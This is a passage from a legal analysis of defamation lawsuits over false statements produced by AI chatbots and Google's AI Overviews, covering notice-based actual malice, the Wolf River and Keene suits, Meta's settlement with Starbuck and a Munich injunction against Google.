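Prior notice is a much stronger basis for Starbuck's case. Volokh explained why in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of a draft article he serialized on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2023. He accepted that a company designing a program is "highly unlikely" to know that it will defame a particular person. But the person can tell the company exactly what is false, for instance that a quotation does not appear in the newspaper the program cites. An employee can check this and add the false assertion to a table. Software can then compare each answer with the table and remove any match before the user sees it, so the company does not have to retrain the model. Volokh argues that if the company does not act fairly promptly and the program repeats the assertion, the company is publishing it with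 knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity.

Volokh supported this with *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" can show actual malice. The plaintiff had made available tapes that supported his side, but nobody at the newspaper listened to them. He also compared AI companies to bookstores, which can be liable for a book they did not write once someone tells them that it contains a specific libel. This comparison answers the objection that no employee composed the chatbot's words.

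Volokh doubted that a company should have to investigate when its program accurately reports a credible source's accusation and the subject disputes it. He also expected the proposed filter to block some harmless text and miss some reworded falsehoods, and thought reasonable steps should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. He would require the company to show that filtering is impractical. In the abstract of the published article, *Large Libel Models*, he wrote only that notice followed by a refusal to act "might" satisfy the actual malice standard. A review in Jotwell adds that if public figures can win this way, private plaintiffs certainly can, since they need to prove only negligence.

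A victim who notifies the company can therefore give it the knowledge that Brown thought would usually be missing. Employees don't have to anticipate the model's words, because an employee who reads the victim's report knows what the model is generating. Volokh thought Starbuck's allegation that Google's executives and lawyers knew and did nothing might be enough. Under the rule Adams applied, Starbuck will also have to show that someone responsible for the output had that knowledge.

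### Does notice cover a differently worded falsehood?

Neither side gave Adams the 2025 notices. She thought it possible that they identified "the same 22 representations" as the complaint. The notices could not have quoted the 22 outputs, which all came later, but they could have reported earlier versions of the same accusations.

Google could argue that actual malice concerns a particular statement. The Georgia judge took that view when she required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known the answer about Walters was probably false. An employee who learns in July that Gemini has invented an assault accusation does not therefore know that it will invent a shooting in October. But notice would be almost useless if it covered only the exact words reported, because language models often phrase the same answer differently.

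Starbuck could reply that it doesn't matter that the invented accusers' names changed from answer to answer, because an employee who knows that no woman has accused him of assault knows that every version is false. Reckless disregard is also enough, and a company that knows its model keeps inventing crimes about one man has a much more specific reason to doubt what the model says about him than OpenAI had in Walters's case.

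Starbuck's argument is convincing for the repeated assault accusations but weaker for the shooting, unless the notices described a general pattern of invented crimes. He could therefore win on some of the 22 statements and lose on others. Google's response to the notices should matter too. If it built a reasonable filter and a reworded accusation got through, it would be hard to call the company reckless, but the change in wording is a poor excuse if nobody acted.

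Another suit against Google may test this more directly. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in northern Illinois, let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. He says he first complained in May 2025, after Google stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error." He alleges that an Overview again said he was serving a life sentence in June 2026, and that others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. The June statement largely repeats the falsehood he had reported, but the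 drug and gun claims are different accusations. Keene also has to prove actual malice, so the court may have to decide whether his earlier complaints help prove it for all of these statements.

### How much the ruling decided

Adams wrote that she could resolve the motion with "established defamation caselaw" and a standard that favors plaintiffs. Her use of existing caselaw counts somewhat against Brown, because she found a possible route to fault without products liability. But the ruling supports only limited conclusions because the standard favors plaintiffs. Adams did not find that Google knew anything or that the right people had read the notices, only that she could not rule out either possibility.

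Durkin's ruling suggests that such suits can survive without Delaware's lenient standard, since federal courts require a plausible claim. Google had told him in January that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a factual dispute, Bot Mutiny reports.

Starbuck's lawyers also allege that other chatbots consult public sources before answering and refused to repeat the accusations about him. This allegation fits Brown's approach well. A private plaintiff could build a negligence claim around such a comparison with safer systems already on the market. Starbuck could use it more narrowly, to help show that Google could have fixed the problem. Google argued that his complaint should have explained how, but Adams found no binding case that required this. In the scenario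 she outlined, however, the responsible employees knew about the falsehoods and did nothing "even while they could do so." To prove that, Starbuck will probably need evidence about what Google's engineers could have changed after August 12, 2025.

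## What do the suits over Bing, Meta AI and Google's search summaries add?

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator known as the Aerospace Professor, sued Microsoft in July 2023, a month after Mark Walters sued OpenAI. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had generated a summary that began with his career and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison." The man who received that sentence was Jeffrey Battle, a terrorist with a differently spelled first name who was convicted of seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, points out that the word "however" combined the two men's biographies into one.

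In Walters's case ChatGPT had invented an accusation, while Bing combined accurate facts about different people. Volokh's suggestion that software should check quotations against the training data would probably not have caught Bing's error. Checking that two sources describe the same person before merging them would have been more useful, and here the spelling was an obvious clue. If Battle could have shown that such a check was feasible in 2023, he would have had the kind of design evidence that Brown described and Walters never offered.

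On October 23, 2024, the federal court in Maryland compelled arbitration, so the dispute went to a private arbitrator and no judge considered the question. Arbitrators usually work in confidence and their decisions do not bind courts, so the case did not change the law. Companies generally obtain such orders by showing that the plaintiff accepted an arbitration clause. That should work less often in defamation cases than in other disputes over software, because many of the people a chatbot defames have never agreed to its terms.

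### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025, six months before he sued Google there. He had seen an image on X of text generated by Meta's AI. The text placed him at the Capitol riot and tied him to the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article from November 2025. His lawyers alleged in Dhillon Law Group's *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025) that Meta AI had also invented a misdemeanor arrest. Starbuck was at home in Tennessee on the day of the riot. He brought a single claim for defamation and asked for about $5 million in compensatory damages, punitive damages and an injunction, The Daily Signal reported. He also said that Meta had kept defaming him after he complained.

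Meta settled in August 2025 without formally responding to the complaint. It made Starbuck an adviser on its AI and said it had made "tremendous strides" in improving accuracy and reducing political bias. The company would not disclose the other terms or whether it was paying him.

Quinn Emanuel suggests that Starbuck's earlier complaints may have given him leverage, although courts typically measure fault at the time of publication. That rule protects a newspaper that learns of an error after printing it. It protects an AI company less, because every new answer is a new publication and the company may have read the complaint by then. But a settlement this early is poor evidence of what a court would have decided. Meta may have feared losing, or it may have wanted to avoid handing over internal documents or to repair its relations with conservatives.

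### Wolf River Electric's lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River, whose legal name is LTL LED, sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

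Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the complaint, quotes an AI Overview that the company's employees found around September 2, 2024. The Overview described Wolf River as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" and listed misleading savings claims, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. Google's search box also suggested the phrase "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement." People who followed that suggestion saw an Overview that included Wolf River among "solar lending companies" the state had sued, although the company makes no loans.

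The first Overview linked to four sources. Two of them, an announcement by the attorney general and a local news story, concerned a real lawsuit from April 2022 against other solar businesses, and Wolf River says neither mentions the company. The others were a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees and a customer's review on Angie's List. Wolf River makes narrower claims about these two, for instance that the article does not report any suit against it by the attorney general. Google may therefore be able to show that some of the criticism in the Overview had a real basis, but the claim that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, which customers mentioned when they cancelled, had none.

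In the complaint, Wolf River cites $388,000 in terminated contracts. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the chief executive had said the statements were false, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company claims far more in total. In a letter served with the complaint, it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 it had raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million. The chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, told the *Times* that competitors were using the false story to win over potential customers. Such losses are plausible but much harder to prove than a cancelled contract, because the potential customers never signed anything.

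Google moved the case to federal court on June 9, 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court in January 2026. He held that Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, because the company knew from the $24.7 million figure in March 2025 that the claim was large enough for federal court. He did not rule on defamation. According to Quinn Emanuel, the case was still in its pre-trial phase in early 2026.

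### Why a private plaintiff is a better test

When a public figure loses for lack of actual malice, the ruling does not show whether the company built its system carelessly. Courts are unlikely to treat Wolf River as a public figure, so it probably has to prove only negligence. A judge or jury would then have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and Brown thinks products liability can help answer that question.

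Documented losses remove two of the easier grounds on which Walters lost, that the reader didn't believe the statement and that it caused no harm. A customer who cancels a $150,000 contract has evidently taken the statement as fact, despite any disclaimer. Financial loss also satisfies any constitutional requirement to prove actual harm. Volokh considers Wolf River's case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones because the company is a private figure and has evidence of loss.

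Wolf River can also make a narrower complaint than Walters, who objected to the release of a fallible model. It can say that the Overview did not match the pages it linked to, and that Google could have taken the precaution of comparing the two before showing the text to anyone. James Keene alleges a similar mismatch in his suit over AI Overviews. According to Bot Mutiny, he says Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, although the article did not say so.

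Wolf River would still need an expert to show that such a comparison was feasible in 2024 at the speed and scale of a search engine, and that it would have caught this error, since automated checks also make mistakes. Google would presumably respond as OpenAI did, with evidence of its testing and of how rarely its summaries are wrong.

Wolf River's complaints to Google could make the case less useful as a test of Brown's proposal, because a jury could find Google negligent for ignoring them without examining how it designed the feature. Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success before it sued. A Google spokesman said the company had "acted quickly to fix" the problem, but The Star reports that a search in November 2025 still returned the false claim about the attorney general. Contracts that customers cancelled before Google heard from Wolf River would be a better test, because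 any carelessness at that stage must have been in the design and testing. The losses claimed for 2024 probably include some of these contracts.

### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google in a dispute much like Wolf River's. Two related German publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam," a combination Google's autocomplete had suggested. One Overview began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices, then described subscription traps and frequent name changes. As in Battle's case, the system had apparently mixed up the plaintiffs with other businesses. The Overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the plaintiffs.

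The judgment, LG München I (2026), is a preliminary injunction. It forbids Google from making or spreading eight allegations about the parent company and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected two further requests, and the plaintiffs did not ask for damages in this proceeding.

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for an interference with someone's rights. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that a search engine that lists other people's pages is only indirectly responsible, and becomes liable once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the Overviews presented the material in their own words and structure and contained assertions that none of the linked pages made. The court attributed the statements to Google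 because Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms.

The plaintiffs did not have to prove fault, and the court did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew. Under the civil code provision the court applied, judges can order anyone who causes such an interference to stop, regardless of intent or carelessness.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know they should not trust AI blindly. The court compared an Overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The Overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be far less useful if users had to check every link, which is a reasonable answer given that Google promotes its summaries as a convenience. In Walters's case, by contrast, warnings about errors had helped OpenAI on both the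 meaning of the output and the question of negligence.

The court classified some of the statements as opinions, which German law protects strongly. It gave that protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and no person had formed them as convictions. The lack of a human mind therefore counted against Google on this point, whereas in Brown's account of American law it makes it harder for the victim to win.

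Google said on June 12 that it planned to appeal, and a spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors," according to Foo's Reuters report, *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). German courts have not settled the issue either. Vetrugno sees several of them converging on liability, including a Hamburg court that in September 2025 applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling from June 1, four days after the Munich judgment, that declined to attribute AI summaries to the search engine's operator because the court thought users understood them as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling on reputation, but the two courts have quite different ideas of what an AI summary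 is. The Federal Court of Justice may address some of these questions in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

### Is the difficulty peculiar to American law?

The Munich court could attribute a statement to Google because Google controlled the system, and the lack of a state of mind was then no obstacle. This suggests that the difficulty Brown describes comes less from chatbots themselves than from a legal requirement to prove fault, especially the American requirement of actual malice.

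But the cases are not fully comparable, because the publishers wanted Google to stop, whereas Wolf River wants compensation. German law generally requires at least negligence before a victim can collect damages for this kind of injury. A German company seeking damages for lost customers would therefore face much the same question as Wolf River about what Google should have done.

The Munich judgment contains a possible answer to that question. The court found that Google could check an Overview against the websites it drew on, and that Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. They had emailed on February 2, 2026, and were told that Google could not process complaints sent to that address. They then used Google's online form, and on February 24 Google asked them for more information. They said a search on February 10 had produced a substantially similar text.

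LG München I left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained. The court refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. A duty that began only after a complaint would be closer to Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal than to strict liability. It would give victims no remedy for customers they lost before discovering the error.

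American courts could not simply copy the Munich approach in a suit for damages, because *Gertz* forbids liability without fault.

### Brown's prediction about settlements

In the November 2025 *Times* article, Brown said she expected few if any of the American cases to reach trial, because a verdict against one company could prompt many claims from other people who had found falsehoods about themselves. If a defendant was vulnerable, she said, "the companies will settle that," adding, "They don't want the risk." She was also among several experts who thought Wolf River's case looked particularly strong, partly because the company could document its losses.

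Meta's settlement fits this view but does not confirm it as a prediction, because Meta settled three months before the article appeared. OpenAI's refusal to settle with Walters also fits, because his case was weak. The parties in the Character.AI suit agreed in principle to settle eight months after the judge let much of the case continue, which is slightly better evidence. But that was a wrongful death case, and its facts would have worried any defendant.

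Google, by contrast, has contested Starbuck's suit, Keene's suit and the German injunction, and it tried to keep Wolf River's case in federal court. Brown's argument was about trials, so this does not refute it. Motions to dismiss are fairly cheap, and a company has more reason to settle after losing one, because it then faces handing over internal documents and having its engineers testify under oath. Google reached that point in Starbuck's suit only in July 2026.

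Her prediction is also hard to disprove, because if a company fights, one can always say it did not think it was vulnerable. Wolf River's case is the exception. Brown called it strong in advance, so a trial would count against the prediction and a settlement would support it. Google might still find it hard to settle on acceptable terms, because Wolf River is asking for at least 280 times the value of the cancelled contracts cited in its complaint.

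This prediction is somewhat at odds with Brown's 2023 argument. If defamation law fits chatbots so poorly that plaintiffs struggle to prove fault, AI companies should have little reason to pay them. Yet Meta settled with a public figure, who would have had to prove actual malice.

The two positions are compatible if the poor fit makes the outcome uncertain rather than always favoring the company. No American jury had decided such a case when Brown spoke, and a developer that expects to win may still settle if one loss would encourage thousands of similar claims. Brown thinks Wolf River's case is strong because the company lost contracts. This is consistent with her earlier argument, since lost contracts prove harm but not that Google was careless. But if Google settles, no court will decide in that case whether a careful developer would have checked the Overview against its sources.
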